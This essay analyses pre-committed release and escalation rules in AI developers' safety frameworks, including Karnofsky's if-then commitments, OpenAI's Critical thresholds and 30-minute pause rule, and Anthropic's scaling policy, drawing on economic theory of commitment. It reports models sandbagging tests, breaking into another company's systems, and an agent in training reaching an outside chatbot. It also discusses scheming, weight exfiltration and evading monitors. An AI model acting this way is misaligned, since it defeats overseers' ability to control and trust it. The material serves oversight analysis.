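# Pre-committed decision rules and tripwires for releasing or escalating AI systems

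## What a pre-committed decision rule for an AI system is

A pre-committed decision rule for an AI system states in advance which observation leads to which action and who acts. Developers of large AI models began to publish such rules in 2023. The observation usually concerns a severe danger, such as a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The action is usually to withhold the model, stop training, or add safeguards before proceeding.

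Most of the rules are if-then commitments, in which a developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place before the developer continues. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk a capability poses, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users do, or protecting the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who wants to run the model needs them. A frontier safety framework is a document in which a company publishes its thresholds for severe risks and how it responds when a model reaches them, though companies use various names for it.

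### A worked example

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes one such rule in detail. Holden Karnofsky made up the example so that no company's commercial or legal concerns would influence it. The rule addresses the danger of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise now. Karnofsky cites an estimate, from testimony to the US Congress, that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus whose genome is public. A model that coached anyone who asked would greatly increase that number.

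The rule applies to any model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may keep it, even undeployed, only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

Every rule of this kind needs an indicator, the quantity or test result that the developer watches. The most direct test here would be to see whether novices can make and release a weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run it. Karnofsky describes more practical substitutes. Volunteers could attempt laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties. A human expert could play a future model over a chat service, which would show where advice helps most, and researchers could build automated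 tests from the transcripts. The developer can also just ask the model questions about biology, as most tests in 2024 did. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to be a useful adviser, but a good score doesn't show much about whether it would be.

The threshold is the value or description at which the indicator counts as reached. Karnofsky gives his numbers in footnotes. The malicious person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent. The rule depends heavily on these figures, since a model that meets a 10 percent threshold may not meet a 50 percent one.

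The next part of the rule is the response, which here is the two conditions on deployment and storage. Somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. One method is to have a "red team" attack them and to accept them only if the team fails. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025), Chris Painter, policy director at METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, pointed out that the safety cases of the time were arguments from inability. The model could not do the dangerous thing, so it hardly mattered whether the safeguards held. Once a model crosses the threshold, that argument no longer applies, and the safety case has to rest on the safeguards.

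The deadline in Karnofsky's example is an event rather than a calendar date. Safeguards against misuse must be in place before deployment, and secure storage must be in place before training produces the dangerous model. He therefore expects the rule to require a pause in development as soon as warning signs appear. Developers also leave a buffer between the level at which they act and the level at which they think the danger begins. Karnofsky reports that under the first policy of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Anthropic would test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods) and aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that training could safely continue during the tests.

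A rule can be clear about the model and still leave open who decides that the line has been crossed. Karnofsky's example does not name anyone. He addresses it to "a company or regulator" and treats enforcement as a separate matter. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) had already listed accountability as a component of a good policy, alongside limits, protections, evaluation and response. Under that component, outsiders should be able to check that the developer carries out its commitments, and the developer should not change the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

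The decision-maker may also decline to follow the rule. An override is a decision by someone with authority to set the rule aside in a particular case. An escape clause is a condition, written into the rule, that suspends it. In 2023, METR suggested an escape clause under which a developer might continue scaling if other developers' scaling posed unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted other ways to prevent them, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Outsiders can read and debate an escape clause before it is used, but they may never learn of an override.

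Karnofsky's example has a default for missing safeguards (do not deploy, do not store) but none for an inconclusive test, even though test results can be wrong. A test can miss a dangerous model, perhaps because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or raise a false alarm about a safe one, perhaps because the model had memorised similar problems.

Karnofsky took up the gap three months later in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). He proposed pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For the weapons example, the model would have to guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task of equal difficulty. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but the developer would have no practical way to find out, so it should assume a strong possibility of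 the dangerous ability and act on it. This is precautionary classification, which means treating a model as past a threshold because the developer cannot show that it is not. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, records that several companies applied this approach in 2025, releasing models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that they would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

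### How a tripwire differs from a warning, a forecast or a principle

Karnofsky uses "tripwire" to mean the dangerous capability itself. A narrower definition is more useful for judging whether a rule is binding. In this sense, a tripwire is a threshold that, once crossed, requires a stated response without a new decision on whether to respond. Many similar mechanisms do not meet this definition.

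An early-warning level only starts further inquiry. When Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 could help with biological misuse, it deliberately set the bar low. If the model had cleared it, Anthropic would have consulted experts and read transcripts at length to find out whether the risk was real or the bar too cautious. The extra time is useful, but a developer whose model crosses such a level can still change nothing. Google DeepMind's first framework fell between an early-warning level and a pre-committed rule. As Karnofsky notes, it defined critical capability levels and listed possible safeguards, but left the company to match safeguards to levels case by case.

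A forecast does not commit anyone to act, even if it comes true, but it can help a company plan. A company that expects a dangerous ability in a few years knows when its security team has to be ready. A rule can also use a forecast as its indicator. For example, OpenAI's December 2023 framework required hardened security once the company reached, or forecast that it would reach, a "high" level of risk.

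In Painter's view, if-then commitments have the advantage that people can accept them without agreeing on forecasts. People who think dangerous abilities are remote have no reason to object, he argues, because if they are right the rule never requires anything. The argument is good if the tests are sufficiently accurate, a condition METR stated in 2023. A sceptic who expects frequent false alarms can be right about the models and still find the rule burdensome.

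A general principle such as "release responsibly" doesn't specify which observations should lead to which actions, so two managers can both sincerely believe in it and still disagree about tomorrow's release. To write a rule, a company has to decide which AI abilities its current protections can't handle and what it would need to handle them.

The alternative to a pre-committed rule is to wait for an incident and then decide how to respond. Karnofsky thinks this is better for some risks. If criminals began to use a model for fraud at scale, for example, the early cases might lead banks to invest in detection before the losses grew very large. If-then commitments suit dangers that come as a few discrete catastrophes, because waiting for the first incident would mean accepting a catastrophe.

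### Release and escalation

Release means making a model available outside the developer, to everyone or to selected users. Escalation is any step that raises a system's scale, access or autonomy, such as a larger training run or internal use with tools. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) made a similar distinction between deployment risks, which come from active use of a model, and containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. Its deployment measures governed when Anthropic could deploy a model, and its containment measures governed when it could train one or continue training. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because Anthropic put misuse by its own staff under deployment, whereas internal use counts as escalation here.

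METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* explains why testing a powerful AI model just before launch may be too late. Checking before sale is enough for most products, such as cars and toys, because the danger begins with the customer. A powerful model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company. Thieves can steal its weights before anyone outside has heard of it, and employees can misuse it in secret. A model that works with little supervision might also pursue goals that nobody intended, sabotage research or copy its weights to outside machines, and some of this could happen during training.

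Decisions to train, use or release a model also differ in how easily a developer can reverse them. A developer can withdraw a model from public access, or stop using it internally, and the risk from that use ends. Training is harder to reverse because, as METR points out, the weights are worth stealing once they exist, even if no further training occurs. The only sure remedy is to delete them, which is presumably what Karnofsky's "or even store" implies. METR's milder 2023 proposal would have had the developer secure the weights as well as it could and build no more such models. A developer cannot undo publishing the weights because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, nobody can recall the copies.

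METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to try to forecast a model's abilities before training it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommended that companies explicitly extend their frameworks to internal deployment and test models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims their developers did not intend, before using them internally. The recommendation suggests that frameworks in April 2025 were mainly about release.

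### What the model can do, and how much harm would follow

Tests of a model provide evidence of what it can do, but much less evidence of how much harm would follow, because that depends on the world around the model. Karnofsky gives the example that if suppliers of DNA synthesis restricted access tightly enough, a would-be attacker might fail even with expert advice. A model that finds flaws in software may help the defenders who patch them as much as it helps attackers.

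He writes in the second paper that, in principle, safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the benefits that a delay postpones. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. A candidate also needed a plausible path from the ability to the harm, a description precise enough to design a limit eval around, and some chance of arriving soon. The safeguards also had to be difficult, because a developer can adopt an easy measure straight away without a rule. Six candidates met these criteria, though support for the claim that they could cause such harm varied widely.

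| Ability | Hardest test Karnofsky proposes | Case for very high damage |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on a chemical or biological weapon | Novices with the model attempt safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, against a control group | Trillions of dollars plausible, by comparison with COVID-19 |
| Raising a moderately resourced state weapons programme to the level of top experts in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally take top experts | Possibly worse than a natural pandemic |
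| Raising such a state's remote cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services | Cyber experts with the model attack consenting partners | Hard to estimate |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery or use of serious software flaws | Vulnerability researchers with the model try to beat their usual rate | Tens of billions a year plausible if attackers outpace defenders |
| Making professional persuasion far cheaper for the same effect | Randomised trials compare AI persuasion with traditional methods | Hard to quantify |
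| Doing the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost | Tasks from real AI research, and signs of faster progress | Extreme but speculative and highly debatable |

Karnofsky calls the list a sketch. It rests on conversations with experts and rough damage estimates, none of which had yet become an in-depth public report. He thinks the case for the two cyber entries is probably weaker than the case for some of the others.

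A developer faces these two uncertainties at different times. It can measure what a model does once the model exists, but it has to judge the harm when it writes the threshold, possibly years earlier. The rule may therefore guard against the wrong thing even if the tests are accurate and the response is prompt. Karnofsky admits that commitments written in 2024 might later look ill-conceived. His partial answer is that many threats call for the same safeguards, especially secure model weights, so some of the preparation should still be useful even if the threshold was badly chosen. Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

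### Where the idea came from

Painter dates the first formulation to early 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, worked it out with advisers including the researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, and METR published the general case a week later. Anthropic describes itself as the first major AI company with such a policy and says the suggestion came from the Alignment Research Center, which METR grew out of. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that perhaps the most notable part of the policy was its promise to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers each promised to publish one.

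The idea predates the term "if-then commitments." Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea in 2023, then took the term from an earlier paper by other researchers and used it in the title of his own paper in September 2024. He discloses in that paper that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure, through her, to both Anthropic and OpenAI. He also doubted that voluntary promises would hold companies back indefinitely when they could make a great deal of money by racing ahead.

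Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. If-then commitments are a key part of these frameworks. Most such initiatives were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices into law. There were still few outside assessments of whether companies followed their frameworks, partly because most of the frameworks were recent and no standardised external audit existed.

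## What the developers' written rules say

The published frameworks share many parts. METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists conditions for halting development, timetables for testing, plans for internal and external oversight, and procedures for revising the policy. According to METR, each policy also reflects its own approach to managing risk. Two developers' promises to halt under some condition can differ greatly in how much they bind, because one developer judges for itself whether the condition holds and the other sets a default for when nobody can tell. OpenAI has written both kinds of rule.

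### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) covers only "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks an ability closely if it meets five criteria, which draw partly on Meta's framework. The ability must have a plausible path to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is new if nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021 and without frontier AI. Because this baseline excludes frontier AI, OpenAI can't dismiss a dangerous ability on the grounds that last year's models already had it.

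Three areas currently meet OpenAI's criteria, and each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI specifies in advance what it must do at each threshold, which Google DeepMind did not do in its first framework.

| Area | High | Duties at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known weapons, compared with the tools of 2021 | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
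| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal deployment | Develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
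| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls | Fully automates AI research |

In all three areas, the main response at the Critical level is for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The timing differs because of how OpenAI defines the two levels. A High ability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. For instance, criminals already break into networks, and a High model would let them do it on a larger scale. They would need access to the model first, so OpenAI can deal with most of the danger by adding safeguards before release, provided nobody steals the weights before then. The High level therefore also requires security controls during development.

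A Critical ability creates a "qualitatively new" kind of threat. In cybersecurity, the targets OpenAI lists that such a model might attack include military systems, industrial systems and OpenAI's own infrastructure. A model that can break into its developer's computers is dangerous even during training, and postponing its launch doesn't remove that danger. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

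The division is less clear in cybersecurity than the general definitions suggest. A High model already needs protection against misalignment (pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI is concerned about a model that has High cyber ability and can work for long periods without direction. If such a model could get past the barriers and monitoring around it, OpenAI might lose its ability to track every other risk.

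OpenAI gives two signs that a model is Critical for self-improvement. The leading indicator is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The lagging indicator is that, for several months, improvements equal to a whole model generation take a fifth of the time they took in 2024. A company that relied on the lagging indicator alone would recognize a Critical model only after those months of faster progress.

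### From a Critical cyber ability to a decision

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with tools but without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

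The first condition requires the model to produce exploits for many systems, but not to attack anyone with them. The second requires a complete and novel attack, which might succeed without using any unknown flaws. In September 2026 OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model. Its *Path to Astra* explained the threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which corresponds to the first condition.

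OpenAI develops or adopts tests to indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it runs a growing set of automated tests and has experts do deeper studies to check that those tests measure the right things. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it also planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model. Under the framework, if a model deliberately underperforms, OpenAI should either find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

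None of these tests automatically determines whether a model has reached the threshold, because the threshold is described in words. OpenAI's definition gives no number for "many" and doesn't list which systems count as hardened. A model that broke into nine of twelve test systems might or might not be Critical, depending on which systems they were and how closely they resembled real ones.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, oversees the framework and recommends which safeguards a model needs. It may recommend approving a deployment or ask for more tests or stronger protection. OpenAI Leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

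An override is therefore hard for an outsider to identify. Suppose the advisory group recommends another month of work on safeguards and Leadership decides to launch. Leadership might be setting the rule aside, or it might be applying the rule as written because it believes the existing safeguards are good enough. The framework gives it the final say on both. OpenAI can comply with the procedure even when its experts disagree with the outcome.

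The instruction to halt at Critical is firmer in one respect, because it names an action that applies by default. But OpenAI can lift the halt itself by specifying what a Critical standard requires. After that, the general duty to have adequate safeguards during development remains, and OpenAI also decides what is adequate.

An arrangement like this depends a good deal on the people who run it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework assigns the formal recommendation to the advisory group, so disbanding the team would not have changed the decision rights on paper, though it could have changed how much expert work reached the people who hold them.

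### What "sufficiently minimize" leaves open

OpenAI may deploy a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the same standard applies to developing a Critical one. The definition of severe harm quantifies the size of the harm but not its likelihood. Two executives could therefore both sign a statement that OpenAI had sufficiently minimized the risk, even if one would accept a one in a hundred chance that a model contributes to thousands of deaths and the other would refuse a one in ten thousand chance.

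The framework gives the phrase some content through a section on how to judge whether safeguards are sufficient and an appendix of illustrative measures. Leaving room for judgement is also defensible. When OpenAI wrote the framework in April 2025, it believed that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and it had no experience of protecting a model that could. Fixed requirements might have committed it to safeguards that turned out to be useless. But the flexible wording allows people who want to launch and people who want to wait to cite the same sentence in support.

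Earlier steps also require judgement. High biological ability means "meaningful" help to a novice, high cyber ability can involve "reasonably" hardened targets, and safeguards must be "robust and effective". Each word may be sensible on its own, but a company has to interpret them one after another in the same decision. Under pressure to release, it could read each one slightly generously without ever taking a position that looked absurd.

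### A rule with a clock and a default

In August 2026, after its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test, OpenAI described a rule for responding to security alerts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

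This is close to a tripwire in the strict sense. OpenAI has named the people who must act, given them a deadline and decided beforehand what happens if the evidence is unclear. A team that wants the run to continue has to show that nothing is wrong. The definition of Critical cyber ability has no such deadline, so whether a model meets it can remain undecided for weeks.

The rule covers evaluations and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, whenever either involves tools. It applies to models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. After OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

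A strict default is probably practical for OpenAI here because a mistaken pause only delays one training run or test, which the team can restart. Classifying a model as Critical may hold up a company's main product, so executives have much more reason to make that decision themselves. However, OpenAI estimated that the monitoring itself added roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored models.

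The 30-minute rule still leaves room for discretion. Someone has to define a critical security boundary and decide how likely a violation must be to merit the highest priority. The research team, which presumably wants its run to finish, helps assess the alert. OpenAI's wording is also softer than some of the coverage. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the procedures call for the teams to pause the run "immediately", whereas OpenAI wrote that it expects them to pause it. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning, and the rule's 30 minutes start only once the alert is sent, so an hour could pass before anyone has to pause the run.

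In an incident on 20 September, an agent in a training run found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. The work stopped after two and a half hours. If the alert had top priority and nobody had shown it to be false, the teams overran the rule's time limit by well over an hour.

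By November OpenAI had set up its monitoring to call security staff and stop the work, without waiting for a human decision, if it detects that a model in the research environment has reached the internet. According to the same account, the frontier models' output also stops if the central system that staff use to halt research workloads fails. OpenAI's firmest rules therefore cover single runs on its own computers, while its rules for releasing a model to the public still depend on what its leaders consider sufficient.

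### The promised rewrite and the reviews between stages

In its August post, OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework* to bring its safeguards for training and deployment together. It described an approach that would build on the current framework and extend beyond it, which is more modest than the rewrite of the whole rulebook that eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported.

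No new version seems to have appeared by late November 2026, so the April 2025 text is apparently still in force. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It offered initial guidelines, said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them, and treated full safety cases as an aspiration. In a November copy of OpenAI's safety news page, *Safety*, the newest posts were about the system for stopping workloads, a cybersecurity model and violence prevention.

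OpenAI has spread its rules over several documents, which makes them harder to follow over time. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI assesses risk using monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents, as well as tests of the model. The 30-minute rule is in a blog post. The *Preparedness Framework* has version numbers and a change log, so readers can compare editions. But OpenAI described the pause procedure as its "current implementation", and outsiders might not learn of a change to it.

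OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, comes closest to the promised combination. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

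During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment because it does not yet trust training alone to make the model behave as intended. Internal deployment is a large step because employees start using the model for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Before this happens, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether staff could notice if it did not. Some tests look for particular failures, such as evading a security restriction. Others replay records of employees' past programming work to see how the new model tends to behave in the same situations. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that it uses for the public.

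The review before external deployment covers more, because the number and variety of users grow quickly and some will try to make the model do harm. OpenAI runs further safety tests. For its most advanced models, it also repeats automated attacks on the safeguards and publishes its evaluation results. For the most capable, it brings in outside testers. It goes back over the alerts from the internal stage to see whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed.

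A change in how OpenAI uses a model triggers these reviews, whereas the duties in the *Preparedness Framework* depend on how capable the model is. OpenAI would therefore still review a model below the High threshold before employees could use it outside isolation. This goes some way towards what *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommended for internal deployment. The reviews still rely on judgement, because "sufficient" evidence of good behaviour is no easier to define than a sufficiently small risk. The Safety Advisory Group *may* examine the decision at each stage, but is not required to.

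OpenAI investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they caused harm, and any employee can propose that the company publicly disclose an incident. If people disagree about publishing it, the advisory group decides. This group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, also recommends the safeguards and may review the move from one stage to the next.

Staff willing to object are a partial check on this. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the advisory group and the board's safety committee after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases. They argued that conduct OpenAI had treated as normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal, which left colleagues guessing what the rules were, and they asked for clear procedures for working with outside experts. Their letter gives one side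 of a dispute. If their colleagues do share the fear they describe, staff will be less willing to use a right to propose disclosure.

### Anthropic's reports and roadmap

Anthropic reorganised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* around two kinds of publication in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It quantifies the risk across all its deployed models in Risk Reports and publishes detailed goals for its safety work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. By May 2026, three further updates had brought the policy to version 3.3.

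A Risk Report can show risks that a threshold for a single model may miss. Several models might each fall just short of a dangerous level and still add up to a considerable risk when millions of people use them. But a risk estimate doesn't oblige anyone to act unless the policy ties it to a response, so a company can publish a worrying figure, explain it candidly and carry on as before.

The roadmap is more like a public list of promised work. One goal was to launch a set of ambitious research projects, and another was to write an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met both, and it replaced the research goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way. Outsiders can ask whether Anthropic has met such a goal without knowing anything about a model's abilities. But Anthropic chooses the goals, and a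 company that is falling behind could set easier ones.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research and development shows how much can depend on a definition. Under the previous version of its policy, if a model crossed the threshold, known as AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

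Anthropic had by then promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on the classification. This resembles precautionary classification because Anthropic did some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, but it still maintained that the model was below the threshold.

Version 3.0 then described a threshold at which AI compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI systems' abilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1 and described the change as a clarification. The choice matters because researchers who work twice as fast may not produce progress twice as fast if they have to wait for scarce computing power. In that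 case, AI would reach the threshold Anthropic chose later than one based on productivity.

The threshold is still lower than OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical self-improvement, which requires progress at five times the 2024 rate. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure from different periods. Testing a single model can't establish whether either threshold has been met, because both depend on a rate of progress. The company has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI, which is again a matter of judgement.

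Anthropic makes these determinations itself, but it has expanded the role of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its mission. Under version 3.2, from April 2026, the trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. These changes do not give the trust the power to stop a release.

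Version 3.1 also made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy does not require it. This helps Anthropic defend a pause against the objection that no threshold required it, but does not commit the company to pausing. Anthropic's first policy included a promise to pause, which made it much easier to hold the company accountable.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its early rules and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer mentioned in the policy, because its methods could not give confident predictions. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the testing interval to six months, partly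 to avoid rushed tests, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance.

The three-day delay was probably harmless, and the case for a longer interval is plausible. But Anthropic could report the breach only because the rule contained a number. If a company rushed its judgement of whether it had "sufficiently minimized" a risk, it would not have missed a comparable deadline, and its own staff might disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. In March 2026 Anthropic published an expanded policy on reporting noncompliance, which added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

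## What theory says about binding a later decision

OpenAI and Anthropic write their own rules, judge for themselves whether a model has triggered them, and can change the text. Governments are in a similar position when they make promises about inflation, taxes or exchange rates. For a long time economists had trouble explaining why a well-meaning government would want to bind itself. A government that isn't bound by a rule can still follow it when it leads to good policy and depart from it when it doesn't. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* recounts that discretion therefore seemed to dominate rules until 1977.

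### Why the best plan may not last

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) argues that a government can make a sensible decision at each point and still end up with the outcome it wanted to avoid. One of its examples is a flood plain where, ideally, nobody would build. If people knew that the government would never pay for dams and levees, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses are there, protecting them will be the best policy, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees.

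Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best at the outset but the same decision-maker, with the same goals, will choose differently later. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness does not cause this, because the government in their model takes the whole future into account. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, found it surprising that the problem arises even in a society where all households have identical tastes.

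The simplest version has two periods. People choose an action x₁, and later the policymaker chooses a policy π₂. What people do depends on the policy they expect. By the time the policymaker chooses, x₁ has already happened, so the policymaker treats it as fixed and leaves out one term that the best plan would have counted:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (the total effect of x₁ on the final outcome)

The later choice agrees with the original plan only if people's earlier behaviour does not respond to the policy they expect, or if that response does not affect the outcome.

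Suppose a developer promised a year ago not to launch a model until its safeguards were ready. The model is now finished, but the safeguards need another month and a rival is about to launch. The developer has paid for the training since making the promise, and it might lose customers to the rival if it waits. Launching could be the best choice even by the developer's original values, for instance if its leaders believe the rival's model is less safe.

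Other people could have predicted that the developer would make an exception. A product team that expects an exception has little reason to schedule time for safeguards, and the missing safeguards then become the reason for the exception. A rival that expects the developer to launch has less reason to hold back. A legislature that instead trusted the promise may have put off writing a law.

On Kydland and Prescott's account, a developer gains nothing by committing to a rule in advance unless the promise changes how people behave before the decision. A release rule that is secret or that nobody believes would therefore need some other justification.

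Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that any departure would be obvious. They also suggested making the rules slow to change except in emergencies, perhaps by having Congress pass monetary and fiscal policy rules that took effect only after two years. Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its policy to version 3.3 between February and May 2026, and with a two-year delay none of those versions could have taken effect before 2028.

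### What makes a promise costly to break

Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up options, provided the other side can see that they are gone. The classic case is a general who burns the bridge behind his army. Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) and *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), studied how people restrict their own later choices by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or imposing a delay. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast, but the plan works only because his crew has orders to ignore him when he asks to be released. Elster came to doubt that constitutions work in the same way, partly because a society has nobody outside it to enforce the restrictions.

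A company that can rewrite its own policy has the same difficulty. It has no way to make a launch impossible, since it can launch a finished model at any time. Deleting the weights would come closest, but it would destroy what the company has just paid for. The company can write a delay or a penalty into its policy, but the leaders who would suffer from it can remove it. The company could also give an outsider the power to stop a launch, which Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does not have.

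The company does have a reputation, and Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, explains how reputation alone can make a rule bind. Governments create central banks and exchange-rate pegs by decree and can abolish them the same way, yet they often make large sacrifices to keep them. Lohmann attributes this to "audience costs". Voters, wage negotiators and investors can see when a government breaks a public commitment, and they punish it, for example by voting it out or moving their capital abroad.

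A large audience can punish a broken commitment heavily, but it is less likely to excuse a justified breach. When France tied the franc to the German mark, millions of voters would have noticed a devaluation and could have punished it, but few would have listened to an explanation of why German reunification had made the peg unsuitable. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a money supply target each year that only specialists followed. The bank regularly missed the target, explained why, and kept its reputation. Experts can tell a justified departure from an opportunistic one, but there are usually too few of them to impose a heavy penalty.

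A developer that launched a model after publicly promising to halt would probably attract wide attention, while a change to an appendix on safeguards would interest a few specialists. Even specialists can't tell when a developer has broken a commitment as vague as "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI's 30-minute limit is specific enough to check, but only by people who learn of the alert. Lohmann supports her theory with cases from central banking and doesn't test it statistically, so her work is better evidence of how reputation can bind decision-makers than of how often it does.

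Partial credibility may still be useful. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, model an authority that makes the best plan it can but abandons it with a fixed, publicly known probability. This probability places the authority on a scale from full commitment to full discretion. Readers of a safety framework can ask where the developer falls on this scale, instead of whether its promise is binding or empty.

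### The case for deciding later

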